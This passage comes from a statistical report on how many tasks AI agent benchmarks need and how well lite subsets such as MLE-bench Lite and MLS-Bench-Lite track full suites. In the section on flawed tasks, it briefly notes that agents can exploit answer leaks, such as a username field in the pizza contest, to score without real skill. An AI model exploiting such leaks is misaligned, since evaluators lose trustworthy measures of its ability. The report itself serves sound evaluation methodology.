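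The formula also gives the smallest gap that a suite of a given size has an 80% chance of detecting:

| Tasks | Suite of this size | Gap if s = 0.5 | Gap if s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | RE-Bench, MLRC-BENCH | 53 points | 26 points |
| 20 | AIRS-Bench, PaperBench | 31 | 16 |
| 22 | Low-difficulty contests in MLE-bench | 30 | 15 |
| 48 | DeltaML-Bench | 20 | 10 |
| 75 | MLE-bench | 16 | 8 |
| 140 | MLS-Bench | 12 | 6 |
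| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 6 | 3 |

The value of s is smaller when the agents succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. It also shrinks when evaluators average several runs of each task, which reduces run noise.

A lead smaller than the one in the table can still be significant. With 75 tasks and s = 0.5, an observed lead of 12 points would pass the test. But an agent that really is 12 points better would show a lead that large only about half the time.

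### Applying it to published leads

In MLE-bench's headline comparison in 2024, o1-preview and GPT-4o differed by 8.2 points. A suite of 75 contests can reliably detect a gap of that size only if s is about 0.25 or less. A value that low is plausible, because both agents failed most contests and Chan and colleagues averaged over repeated runs.

Confirming R&D-Agent's 0.9-point lead over Neo on the same benchmark, however, would take about 6,000 contests even with s = 0.25. That is more than the 5,673 Kaggle contests from which Chan and colleagues selected theirs.

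When a benchmark has already reported a lead and its standard error, the formula becomes

tasks needed = current tasks × (2.8 × standard error / lead)²

Claude Opus 4.6's lead of 1.20 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro on MLS-Bench has a standard error of 2.39 across 12 research areas. Confirming a lead of that size would take about 370 areas. Confirming Claude Sonnet 4's lead over GPT-5 on DeltaML-Bench would take about 4,200 tasks.

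These estimates assume that the true gap equals the observed one, which is what's in doubt. If Claude were really 5 points better than Gemini, 22 areas would be enough. It is safer to take s from earlier results but set d to the smallest gap that would matter for the decision.

Adding tasks doesn't correct grading errors. On SWE-bench Verified, Dong and colleagues find that neighbours in the top ten are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart and never more than 1.4. The top two agents in Liu and colleagues' analysis disagreed on about 7% of the tasks. With that much disagreement, detecting a 1.4-point gap would take about 2,900 tasks, and detecting a 0.3-point gap would take over 60,000. But when other researchers strengthened the benchmark's tests, 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions failed, and this rate varied between agents by about 2 points. A suite of 60,000 tasks with the original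 tests would give very precise scores, but they would still contain grading errors larger than the gaps between neighbours.

### Why seven tasks are a special case

The 53-point figure for seven tasks is too low because the formula assumes that s is known, whereas evaluators usually have to estimate it from the same tasks. With seven tasks, estimating s raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 standard errors to 2.45. Sakai gives a correction that adds 1.96²/2, or about 1.9 tasks, to the formula's answer. This addition is negligible for a suite of 75 tasks but is more than a quarter of a suite of seven. With the correction, the smallest gap that seven tasks can detect is about 62 points.

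The bell curve also describes so few results poorly. An exact test instead works through all the ways chance could have assigned the wins. On seven pass/fail tasks with one run each, it gives a significant result only if one agent wins at least six tasks and loses none, which is an observed gap of at least 86 percentage points. Winning five and tying two isn't enough, since that would happen by chance 6% of the time.

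RE-Bench and MLRC-BENCH grade on continuous scales, which makes ties rare and keeps more information. If one agent beats another on all seven tasks, its lead is significant, because one of two equally good agents would win all seven only 1.6% of the time. If the differences are also similar in size across tasks, s is small and a smaller gap can be detected.

Significance tests can disagree on small suites. Smucker, Allan and Carterette compared three standard tests on search-engine experiments. The tests gave nearly the same answers with 50 tasks but disagreed more as the number of tasks fell towards ten.

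### How many topics a search-engine test needs

Researchers who evaluate search engines have worked on this problem since the 1970s. Their equivalent of a task is a *topic*, which consists of something a user might want to know and human judgements of which documents are relevant to it. A search engine's performance varies a lot from topic to topic, just as an agent's does from task to task.

*A few good topics* (Guiver, Mizzaro and Robertson, 2009) collects earlier estimates of how many topics an evaluation needs. In 1976, Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen thought that fewer than 75 topics were of little use, that 250 were usually acceptable and that 1,000 were sometimes necessary. In 2000, Buckley and Voorhees put the minimum at 25 and called 50 better. A 2008 study of statistical power arrived at 150.

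The answers differ partly because the researchers were considering different measures and different gaps between methods. In *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, Buckley and Voorhees (2000) say that a measure based on only the first ten results needs many more than 50 topics or a very large gap between the two methods.

Voorhees and Buckley (2002), in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, estimated error rates from real results instead of a formula. For each number of topics and size of observed gap, they calculated how likely another topic set of the same size was to lead to a different conclusion. They did this directly for up to 25 topics and extrapolated to larger sets. The error rates were higher than they had expected.

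Sakai went back to formulas, using variance estimates from past competitions. The table gives the number of topics needed for news search at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, for two measures that run from 0 to 1. Average precision depends on the whole list of results, while nERR depends mostly on the first few relevant documents. With more than two systems, the gap is measured between the best and the worst.

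| Gap to detect | Average precision, 2 systems | 10 systems | 100 systems | nERR, 2 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 289 | 588 | 1,520 | 702 |
| 0.10 | 73 | 148 | 381 | 176 |
| 0.20 | 19 | 38 | 96 | 45 |

One measure requires more than twice as many topics as the other, which suggests that curators of AI benchmarks should choose the scoring rule before deciding the size of the suite. With either measure, a collection of 50 topics, which is a common size, is too small to reliably detect a gap of 0.10.

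The columns for 10 and 100 systems understate how many tasks a full ranking needs. Sakai's calculation for several systems is for detecting whether any of them differ, not which ones. Testing every pair requires a stricter threshold. AIRS-Bench's 14 agents make 91 pairs, and dividing the 5% risk of a false alarm among them raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.46. The number of tasks needed to detect a given gap then grows by a factor of 2.4.

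Sakai also found that checking fewer results per topic makes it practical to include more topics. When the top 100 results from each system were checked by hand, a collection needed 76 topics and about 731 judgements per topic. When only the top ten were checked, the measurements were noisier and the collection needed 101 topics, but only 96 judgements for each. This cut the total number of judgements by more than 80%, with the same ability to detect a gap of 0.10. Curators of AI benchmarks could make the same trade where grading is a large part of the cost, as in PaperBench, but for most research suites the main cost is running the agents.

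### The reliability of a whole ranking

The formula for two agents requires a specific gap, but a ranking of many models contains many gaps of different sizes. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, compares variances instead. It separates the variation in scores due to lasting differences between the people or models tested from the variation due to each of the test's conditions.

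Education researchers used it to study exams in which pupils carry out practical tasks, such as a science experiment, instead of answering many short questions. Each task takes a long time, so an exam can include only a few. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Baxter and Gao, 1993) found that the choice of tasks was the largest source of error in such exams in mathematics and science. A pupil who did well on one experiment often did badly on another, and a reliable score required many tasks.

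For AI models, Hardy and colleagues use this formula for n tasks and k scaffolds:

reliability = M / (M + MT/n + MS/k + R/(n × k))

M is the variance of the models' general levels. MT is the variance of model-task interactions, and MS is the variance of model-scaffold interactions. R is the residual, which includes run noise. Task difficulty and overall scaffold quality don't appear because they cancel in a ranking.

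Reliability is also the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and their true levels. If both follow a bell curve, it converts into the share of pairs of models that the benchmark puts in the right order:

share of pairs in the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(√reliability) / π

with the arcsine in radians. A reliability of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.8 means 85%. A reliability of zero gives 50%, the same as guessing.

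The model-by-scaffold term covers cases where one model benefits more from a scaffold than another does. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports an experiment with three models and four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o tied for first under one scaffold and came last under another. The experiment is only an illustration, because there was one run per task and many of the differences in score were a single task.

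### What more tasks can't fix

As the number of tasks grows, MT/n and R/(n × k) shrink towards zero, but M and MS/k don't change. The reliability therefore approaches

ceiling = M / (M + MS/k)

and no number of tasks can take it higher. In an invented example, suppose that M = 1, MT = 1, MS = 0.5 and R = 3.

| Tasks | 1 scaffold | 2 scaffolds | 4 scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
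| 20 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 75 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 140 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Unlimited | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

With one scaffold, increasing the number of tasks from 20 to 140 raises the reliability from 0.59 to 0.65. Running the 20 tasks with a second scaffold as well raises it to 0.73 and takes 40 runs per model instead of 140.

Solving the formula for n gives the number of tasks needed for a target reliability T:

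n = (MT + R/k) / (M × (1 − T)/T − MS/k)

For a target of 0.8 with four scaffolds, this is 1.75/0.125 = 14 tasks. With three scaffolds it is 24. With two, the denominator is zero, so the suite would approach 0.8 as tasks were added but never reach it. With one, the result is negative, so the target is out of reach.

### Reliability on nine agent benchmarks

In October 2026, Hardy and colleagues estimated these variances from 29,923 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, each scored as a pass or a fail. They added terms for the scaffold and its interactions to their log-odds model and fitted it with a Bayesian method, which produces many plausible sets of variances instead of a single best estimate. They then calculated the reliability for each set. The table gives the medians.

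| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Models, unlimited tasks | Fixed model-scaffold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
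| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

For agents, meaning fixed combinations of model and scaffold, reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994. By the conversion above, the benchmarks rank about 92% to 98% of pairs of agents in the right order. For models, reliability ranges from 0.148 to 0.841, which corresponds to about 63% to 87% of pairs in the right order.

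The same runs give both results. In a ranking of agents, the advantage of a good scaffold counts towards the agent's level. All the remaining error comes from tasks and shrinks as more tasks are added, so there is no ceiling below 1. In a ranking of models, however, an advantage that depends on the scaffold is error.

Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the models' reliability most on τ-bench Airline, by 0.097. Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, would gain 0.005. The number of tasks is also a poor guide to reliability across benchmarks. CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks and the highest reliability for models, while the two benchmarks with 300 or more tasks are among the less reliable.

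The three benchmarks closest to scientific research are at the top of the table: CORE-Bench Hard, SciCode (writing code for scientific problems) and ScienceAgentBench (analysing scientific data). This is encouraging for research benchmarks, but three is a small sample. SciCode's figure also calls for caution, because every model solved fewer than 10% of its tasks. Hardy and colleagues note that when many scores are that low, reliability is higher if calculated from log-odds than from pass rates.

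A benchmark can have high reliability for agents and still be unable to separate the leaders. AssistantBench has a reliability of 0.935 with 33 tasks, but a suite of that size can detect only gaps of about 24 points or more if s = 0.5. Reliability is high when the agents differ widely as a group, and it would fall if only the best few were compared, as it did for the top ten on SWE-bench Verified.

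### Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks

If the claim is about agent tasks in general, a model's special strength on one benchmark also counts as error. *AI Cartography* (2026) counts it this way when estimating the reliability of an average over six benchmarks. Adding benchmarks reduces this error, but adding tasks from the same benchmark does not.

Hardy and colleagues estimate that drawing a fixed number of tasks from all nine benchmarks instead of one raises the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. The table below uses their published variances to show where the gain comes from, assuming 126 tasks and one scaffold per model.

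| Variance | One benchmark, 126 tasks | Nine benchmarks, 14 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between models | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Error from scaffolds | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Error from benchmarks | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Error from tasks and noise | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Reliability | 0.45 | 0.73 |

These results differ slightly from 0.44 and 0.75 because they come from a single set of average estimates. The whole improvement comes from dividing the error from benchmarks by nine. With unlimited tasks from a single benchmark, the result would be only 0.46.

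Sampling tasks from each benchmark also saves money. Running everything on the leaderboard costs more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

The nine benchmarks include tasks such as booking flights and browsing shopping sites, so a ranking based on all of them is weak evidence of AI research capability. A closer equivalent for AI research would be to take some tasks from each of several research suites built by different teams, such as MLE-bench, PaperBench and MLS-Bench, instead of adding more Kaggle contests to MLE-bench. Nobody appears to have estimated the variances for such a collection. The calculation also assumes that each added benchmark distinguishes models about as well as the others and requires no extra resources to set up.

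### Absolute scores need more tasks

A ranking can be reliable when absolute scores are not, because differences in task difficulty count as error only in the scores. Hardy and colleagues estimate that the variance of task difficulty within a benchmark is 5.8, almost ten times the variance between models. They found absolute scores less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, with reliability close to zero on several, and concluded that the data can't support any reliable absolute score.

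For a pass rate p on n tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks is at most √(p(1 − p)/n). For o1-preview's medal rate of 16.9% on 75 contests, this upper bound is 4.3 percentage points, while the published margin from reruns is 1.1 points. Chan and colleagues would have needed about 1,400 contests to guarantee a standard error of 1 point.

### How far to trust the estimates

The formula implies a ceiling, but its height depends on variances that are hard to estimate. Each of the nine benchmarks has results for only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on one benchmark each. Some scaffolds were built for the benchmark they appear on, so the 13 aren't a random sample.

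The resulting uncertainty is large. Hardy and colleagues estimated how well two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the same models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate is 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58, and 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.95. The intervals are wide but don't overlap, so the difference between the two benchmarks is fairly clear.

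The estimated size of the interactions between models and tasks also depends on the method. Hardy and colleagues' main method attributes 1% to 11% of the variation in results to these interactions, while an alternative based on distances between results attributes 40% to 57%. Hardy and colleagues treat the alternative's figures as an upper limit because it has no separate term for noise. Most combinations of task, model and scaffold have only one run, which makes it hard to tell a model's real weakness on a task from bad luck.

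Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If the next generation of models is more alike than the present one, M and the reliability will both fall, even with the same tasks. Curators who want to tell future models apart should therefore plan for smaller gaps than they see today.

All of these formulas assume that tasks behave like independent random draws, and curators choose them by hand. Overlap between tasks makes a suite effectively smaller. If tasks come in groups of g, and the differences between two agents have a correlation of r within each group, then n tasks are worth only

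n / (1 + (g − 1) × r)

independent ones. With groups of three and a correlation of 0.5, a suite of 48 tasks is worth 24, and the smallest detectable gap rises from 20 points to 29. Adding more variants of existing tasks would therefore help much less than the formula for two agents suggests.

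## Lite subsets compared with their full suites

Many evaluators run only a *lite subset* of a suite, a fixed selection of tasks that is cheaper to run, and compare their agent's results with those of other agents on the same subset. How well these results predict performance on the full suite depends on how the curators chose the tasks.

### How curators chose three subsets

| Subset | Tasks | What the curators kept | Cost of one pass |
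|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench Lite | 22 of 75 | All the low-complexity contests | 528 GPU-hours instead of 1,800 |
| MLE-bench-30 | 30 of 75 | 5 low-, 20 medium- and 5 high-complexity contests | 720 GPU-hours instead of 1,800 |
| MLS-Bench-Lite | 30 of 140 | Central, difficult questions from all 12 areas | 99.2 H100-hours instead of 704.7 |

The first two costs assume 24 hours and one GPU per contest.

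MLE-bench Lite is meant to cost less to run than the full suite. In their paper, Chan and colleagues recommend its low-complexity contests to anyone who can't afford to run all 75 contests in the full suite. According to their slides, the Lite datasets take up 158 gigabytes, compared with 3.3 terabytes for the full suite.

Lite differs from the other 53 contests in subject as well as difficulty. Fourteen of its 22 contests involve classifying images, text or audio, and none involves object detection, image segmentation or forecasting. Some of its contests are also closely related. In two, agents convert written text into its spoken form, one in English and one in Russian, and two others come from the same series of practice contests on tabular data.

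OpenAI used MLE-bench-30 in its system card for GPT-5. Hambardzumyan and colleagues used it to test their agent because it covers a wider range of difficulty than Lite. Medium contests make up two-thirds of MLE-bench-30, compared with half of the full suite.

For MLS-Bench-Lite, Lyu and colleagues picked questions that researchers in each area consider central and that remain hard for AI. The tasks they picked also use less compute, at 3.3 H100-hours each compared with 5.5 for the 110 tasks left out.

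Evaluators can also cut costs without dropping tasks. PaperBench's cheaper variant, Code-Dev, keeps the same papers but grades only the code that agents write, without running it to check the results. This avoids having to choose a subset, but it measures a narrower skill.

### Lite and full scores on the MLE-bench leaderboard

In April 2026, the public MLE-bench leaderboard had 26 entries with medal rates for both Lite and the full suite. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.90 for all 26 entries, but 0.81 for the 19 that score above 29% overall. The other seven, mostly from 2024, are much weaker and easy to rank on any set of contests, which raises the tau for the full list.

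Overlap inflates even this figure, because the Lite contests make up 29% of the full suite. Comparing Lite with only the other 53 contests lowers tau to 0.73.

The agreement almost disappears in the middle of the leaderboard. For the eight entries that score between 35% and 51% overall, tau is 0.15 between Lite and the full suite, and 0.08 between Lite and the other 53 contests.

| Medal rate, % | Hours per contest | Lite (22) | Other 53 | All 75 |
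|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeroo | 24 | **68.2** | **43.4** | **50.7** |
| Thesis | 24 | 65.2 | 41.5 | 48.4 |
| MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5 | 24 | **68.2** | 34.0 | 44.0 |
| Famou-Agent | 24 | 62.1 | 35.8 | 43.6 |
| Operand ensemble | 24 | 63.6 | 29.6 | 39.6 |
| MLE-STAR-Pro-1.0 | 12 | 66.7 | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| InternAgent | 12 | 62.1 | 25.8 | 36.4 |
| R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | 12 | **68.2** | 21.4 | 35.1 |

The correlation is low partly because the entries were picked from a narrow range, which lowers any correlation. But the eight agents' scores also span only 6 points on Lite, or four medals in 66 runs, compared with 22 points on the other contests. A suite of 22 tasks can reliably detect only gaps of about 15 to 30 points, so Lite is very unlikely to rank these agents correctly.

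Three of the agents, Leeroo, MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5 and R&D-Agent with GPT-5, tie for first place on Lite with a medal rate of 68.2%. But on the contests outside Lite, R&D-Agent wins medals in only half as many runs as Leeroo. R&D-Agent had 12 hours per contest and the other two had 24, which may explain some of the difference, since extra time raised PiEvolve's score more outside Lite than on it.

Leeroo and MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5 both had 24 hours, so the time limit can't explain the difference between them. Leeroo leads by 9.4 points on tasks outside Lite, about six times the standard error from reruns. The leaderboard counts Leeroo's missing runs as failures, so its true lead could be larger.

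Agents with the same score outside Lite can also have very different scores on it. R&D-Agent with GPT-5, an earlier version of R&D-Agent with o3 and GPT-4.1, and the first ML-Master all win medals in 21.4% of runs on the other 53 contests. On Lite they score 68.2%, 51.5% and 48.5% respectively. R&D-Agent's improvement with GPT-5 was entirely on the easy contests, so someone who saw only the Lite results would overestimate how much better it had become at machine-learning engineering.

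Lite more reliably predicts which of two agents will score higher on the full suite when their Lite scores are far apart. No two entries more than 7 points apart on Lite are in the opposite order overall. This is partly because a large lead on Lite counts towards the full score, which is how R&D-Agent with GPT-5 stays ahead of Neo overall.

### Headline results from Lite alone

Some well-known results exist only for Lite. Google Research's *MLE-STAR* announcement reports medals in 63% of the Lite contests. *MLE-STAR* (2025) explains that running all 75 contests in the full suite would have been expensive. Two later versions of the agent score 66.7% and 68.2% on Lite but 38.7% and 44.0% on the full suite, so the original would probably have scored around 40% or less there.

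*Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) presents HASTE, an agent that builds up reusable skills as it works through the contests. HASTE won medals in 17 of the 22 Lite contests, or 77.3%, with a 12-hour limit and a model that wasn't among the most advanced. That score is close to those of the best agents on the leaderboard. According to the paper, differences of less than 5 points on Lite are within the noise, and HASTE's score comes from one long campaign rather than repeated runs.

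This margin does not account for the choice of contests. The six leaderboard entries that score between 74% and 81% on Lite score between 52.0% and 62.7% on the full suite, so HASTE's result is compatible with quite different full-suite scores.

### How MLE-bench-30 compares

Three agents on the leaderboard also have published results for MLE-bench-30. The "expected" column shows what each would score on the 30 contests if it did as well on them as on the average contest of the same difficulty.

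| Medal rate, % | Lite | All 75 | Expected on the 30 | Actual on the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLEvolve | 80.3 | 61.3 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| PiEvolve, 24 hours | 80.3 | 61.3 | 59.2 | 54.4 |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 75.8 | 56.4 | 53.6 | 52.2 |

The order of the three agents is consistent with the full suite. MLEvolve and PiEvolve tie on all 75 contests, and the 3.4-point gap between them on the 30-contest subset is about one standard error. But PiEvolve scores almost 5 points lower on the subset than expected. Matching the mix of difficulties therefore doesn't guarantee the right score, because an agent can do unusually badly on the particular contests in the subset.

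Changing the measure has a larger effect. In Hambardzumyan and colleagues' percentile results, MLEvolve leads PiEvolve by 10 points, and ML-Master 2.0 also passes PiEvolve, 57.6 to 54.1.

Which agent leads on MLE-bench-30 after 24 hours also depends on the measure. CobraAgent wins medals in 78.9% of its runs, and AIRA_2 with Gemini 3.1 in 72.2%. But AIRA_2 has a higher average percentile (81.5 against 72.7) and wins gold in 41.1% of its runs, compared with 16.7% for CobraAgent. A claim based on these 30 contests needs to state the measure as well as the subset.

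### The mix of areas in MLS-Bench-Lite

MLS-Bench-Lite includes every research area in the full suite, but in different proportions. Robotics has five of the 30 tasks, up from 9% of the full suite to 17%. Reinforcement learning falls from 13 tasks to one, or from 9% to 3%.

These changes are enough to affect the ranking of the five models that Lyu and colleagues ran on all 140 tasks. The table shows each model's area scores from the full suite, weighted by the number of Lite tasks in each area.

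| | Full suite, areas equal | Full-suite scores, Lite's mix of areas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.0 | 37.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.9 | 35.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 23.2 | 22.9 |

DeepSeek moves ahead of GPT-5.4 with Lite's mix of tasks, mainly because it scores more than 9 points higher on robotics. Averaging scores within each area and then across areas would prevent this.

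The calculation covers only the effect of the mix. The models' actual order on Lite also depends on how they do on its 30 particular tasks. If the gaps between models vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 24 points, as in the invented example at the start of this report, the gap on a random 30-task subset would typically differ from the full suite's by about 4 points. That is more than Claude's lead over Gemini or GPT-5.4's over DeepSeek, but less than the 7 points between Gemini and GPT-5.4. Lite should therefore usually keep the top two models ahead of the other three, but the order within each group could easily change.

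### Ten models with a smaller budget

Lyu and colleagues allowed 20 actions and up to three tests per task for the five models they ran on the full suite, but eight actions and one test per task for the ten they ran only on MLS-Bench-Lite.

Every model in the first group improved after its first test, so final scores from that group are not comparable with scores from the second. A newer model could look worse than its predecessor only because it could not revise its first attempt.

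Lyu and colleagues report the first-test score for both groups, which makes the comparison fairer but still not equal. A model with only one test cannot improve on its result afterwards, and it is instructed to check its code carefully beforehand. A model with three tests can take a risk on the first, and can also make more edits before testing. These differences could favour either group, and measuring their effect would require running all 15 models with the same budget.

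### A direct check on ALE-Bench

*ALE-Bench* (2025), which introduced the programming contest suite of the same name, measures how well the suite's lite version agrees with the full one. It recalculates 73 sets of full-suite results using only the contests in the lite version. Spearman's rho between the two rankings is 0.87 and Kendall's tau is 0.70.

A tau of 0.70 means that about 15% of pairs of results, or roughly 400 of 2,628, are in the opposite order. The overlap between the two versions inflates this agreement. Most of the 73 results come from 22 models that each wrote solutions in three programming languages, so they don't represent 73 separate models.

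The lite version of ALE-Bench deliberately includes harder problems, and scores on it tend to be lower than on the full version. *ALE-Bench* therefore advises comparing systems only within the same version. The same advice applies to MLE-bench, where scores tend to be higher on Lite than on the full suite. An agent that scores 65% on MLE-bench Lite is very likely worse than one that scores 60% on the full suite.

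### Flawed tasks in a subset

A faulty task has more influence in a small subset than in the full suite. MLE-bench's maintainers list known problems with 11 of its 75 contests, and five of those 11 are among the 22 in Lite. That is 23% of Lite's contests, compared with 11% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, since a random draw of 22 contests would include five or more faulty ones about 18% of the time.

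Lite's worst fault is in a contest to predict whether people who ask strangers online for a free pizza will get one. The data include the giver's username, if known, which reveals the answer. An agent that notices this can make perfect predictions without learning anything about the requests. The maintainers say the contest should be dropped.

In three other Lite contests, the best human score is barely above the median, so a tiny change in an agent's score can decide whether it gets a medal. This makes the result noisier. The fifth contest's sample submission is missing columns.

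Three more contests outside Lite leak information about the answers. The atom-pair contest described at the start of this report is also outside Lite and is faulty because its file of atomic positions lacks the test molecules. An agent that would fail all four leaky contests without cheating could gain up to 4.5 points on Lite and 5.3 points on the full suite by exploiting every leak. Lite is therefore no more vulnerable to cheating overall, but a single contest on Lite can account for most of the 6-point range among the eight agents in the middle of the leaderboard.

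The maintainers have postponed repairs until a second version of the benchmark, to avoid invalidating existing results. Until then, evaluators can report their Lite score both with and without the pizza contest, regardless of which agent benefits. This takes no extra work.

### Subsets of subsets

Some evaluators reduce the subsets further. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) analyses ten MLE-bench contests, six of low complexity and four of medium. Two of the ten have known faults, including the pizza contest, which now counts for 10% of the score.

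*MLExpert* (2026) uses 12 of the 30 tasks in MLS-Bench-Lite, one per area, to compare a specially trained model with the model it started from. Both score zero on a task about reconstructing 3D scenes, so only the other 11 tasks can distinguish them. On a language-model task, the trained model scores 0.39 and the original 0.15. This difference adds 2 points out of 100 to the trained model's average lead over the 12 tasks, but would add only 0.8 points over all 30 tasks and less than 0.2 over the full suite of 140.

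*Frontis-MA1* (2026) points out the same problem with NatureBench Lite, which has only ten tasks from a benchmark of scientific problems, so each task changes the score by ten percentage points. The tasks cover all six of the benchmark's scientific fields. Unlike MLS-Bench-Lite, the selection favours moderately easy tasks. A Lite subset can therefore be easier or harder than its full suite.

### Tasks that agents have trained on

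A popular subset is also more likely to overlap with training data. MLS-Bench-Lite appeared in May 2026, and *JANUS* was using it as its main benchmark by October.

*Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trains models to judge which research ideas are worth testing, then evaluates them on MLS-Bench-Lite. Some of the subset's 30 tasks also supplied training data. The paper keeps these tasks in the evaluation to report a result for the complete official subset. A second score without the overlapping tasks would show whether the improvement depends on them.

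The overlap in *MLToolBench* (2026) is less direct. Some of its artificial training problems draw on the same sources as MLS-Bench tasks, but the evaluation uses the official tasks. *MLToolBench* gives agents five hours to explore each task, whereas Lyu and colleagues set a limit on actions. Its scores can be used to compare its trained models with the original model, which scored 12.8, but not to rank them against the models Lyu and colleagues tested.

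### More tasks or more repeats

Supporters of lite subsets can argue that running fewer tasks allows for repeated runs. Three passes through MLE-bench Lite take 66 runs, slightly fewer than the 75 in one pass through the full suite. *Praxist* (2026) ran its agent once on each contest in the full suite, and acknowledges that its medal rates therefore include no estimate of variation between passes.

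For a general comparison between two agents, the single full pass is usually the better choice. The variance of the average gap is

(variance between tasks + run noise / repeats) / number of tasks

Repeating the same tasks reduces only the noise between runs, while adding tasks also reduces the error from the choice of tasks. If the two sources have equal variance and the tasks are a random sample, the standard error for three passes through 22 tasks is 1.5 times that for one pass through 75. The Lite contests aren't a random sample, so their disadvantage is greater than this.

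Repeated runs are more useful when the question is about the particular tasks in the subset, such as whether an agent solves a contest reliably or got lucky once. They also help developers testing a change to their own agent. Two versions of one agent probably have similar strengths and weaknesses, so the gap between them should vary less from task to task, and random variation between runs becomes a larger part of the error.

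Even Lite is too expensive for some evaluators to repeat. Because of the cost, *Frontis-MA1* reports only one run per contest for Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, compared with three for some of its own configurations. Without a cheaper option, many smaller teams could not have taken part, and Lyu and colleagues would have had results for five models instead of 15.

### Which claims each subset supports

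MLE-bench Lite is useful for testing changes to an agent and for finding large differences between agents on routine problems. It is becoming less useful for comparing the best agents, because their scores are close to the ceiling. A medal rate on Lite is evidence of how well an agent performs on easy Kaggle contests, and headlines should describe it that way.

MLE-bench-30 is a better basis for claims about Kaggle-style engineering in general, because most of its contests are of medium difficulty. It can't show much about easy or hard contests separately, because it has only five of each, and one contest changes the result for its group by 20 percentage points.

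MLS-Bench-Lite supports broad comparisons of how well models improve machine-learning methods, provided that the models have the same budget and haven't trained on the tasks. It is too small for claims about a particular area. Only three of its tasks concern language models, and only one, on protecting the privacy of training data, concerns trustworthy learning. The full suite's 18 language-model tasks are more useful for claims about language-model research than all 30 tasks in Lite.

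## Selecting a small subset that keeps the ranking

MLE-bench Lite and MLS-Bench-Lite consist of tasks that their curators judged to be easy, central or difficult. Once several agents have run a full suite, a curator can instead use their results to look for a subset on which the next agent would rank about where it would on the full suite.

Most work on this problem concerns question-answering benchmarks. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) estimated models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions, from 100 selected questions. Agent suites are harder to shrink because they start with far fewer tasks and have far fewer past results to learn from.

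### Ways to choose tasks

| Method | What the curator keeps |
|---|---|
| Random | Any k tasks, drawn by lot |
| Stratified | Equal numbers from each research area or level of difficulty |
| Greedy | The task that best predicts agents' full scores, then the task that most improves the prediction, and so on |
| Difficulty band | Tasks that a middling share of past agents solved |
| Item response theory | Tasks that a statistical model rates as most informative about ability |

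Random selection needs no past results. Stratified selection covers every area. Greedy selection can avoid tasks that duplicate each other, but it is prone to overfitting. With 30 agents and 100 tasks, a few tasks will match the full ranking by luck, and a greedy search will pick them.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes a more careful method. It adds questions one at a time, balancing how informative each is about the full score against how much it overlaps with the questions already chosen. With past results from 30 models, this method predicted scores and rankings better than the others tested, but it did poorly with results from very few models.

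In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) selected subsets of tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. They started with random subsets and swapped tasks in and out until the pattern of results resembled the full suite's. They then looked for the smallest subset that kept Spearman's rho with the full suite's ranking at 0.95 or more for agents left out of the selection. This took 50 of the 295 tasks in OSWorld but 52 of the 63 in OSWorld2, and 26 and 38 tasks on two other benchmarks. If research suites are similar, shrinking one that has only 20 tasks would gain little.

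### Why a 50% pass rate is most informative

Item response theory comes from educational testing. Its two-parameter version gives an agent's chance of solving a task as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is its *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates stronger agents from weaker ones. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

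How much one attempt reveals about ability depends on two quantities. One is how fast the chance of success rises with ability, which is the slope of the curve:

dp/dθ = a × p(1 − p)

The other is the noise in a single pass-or-fail result, whose variance is p(1 − p). Statisticians define the *Fisher information* of an attempt as the squared slope divided by the variance:

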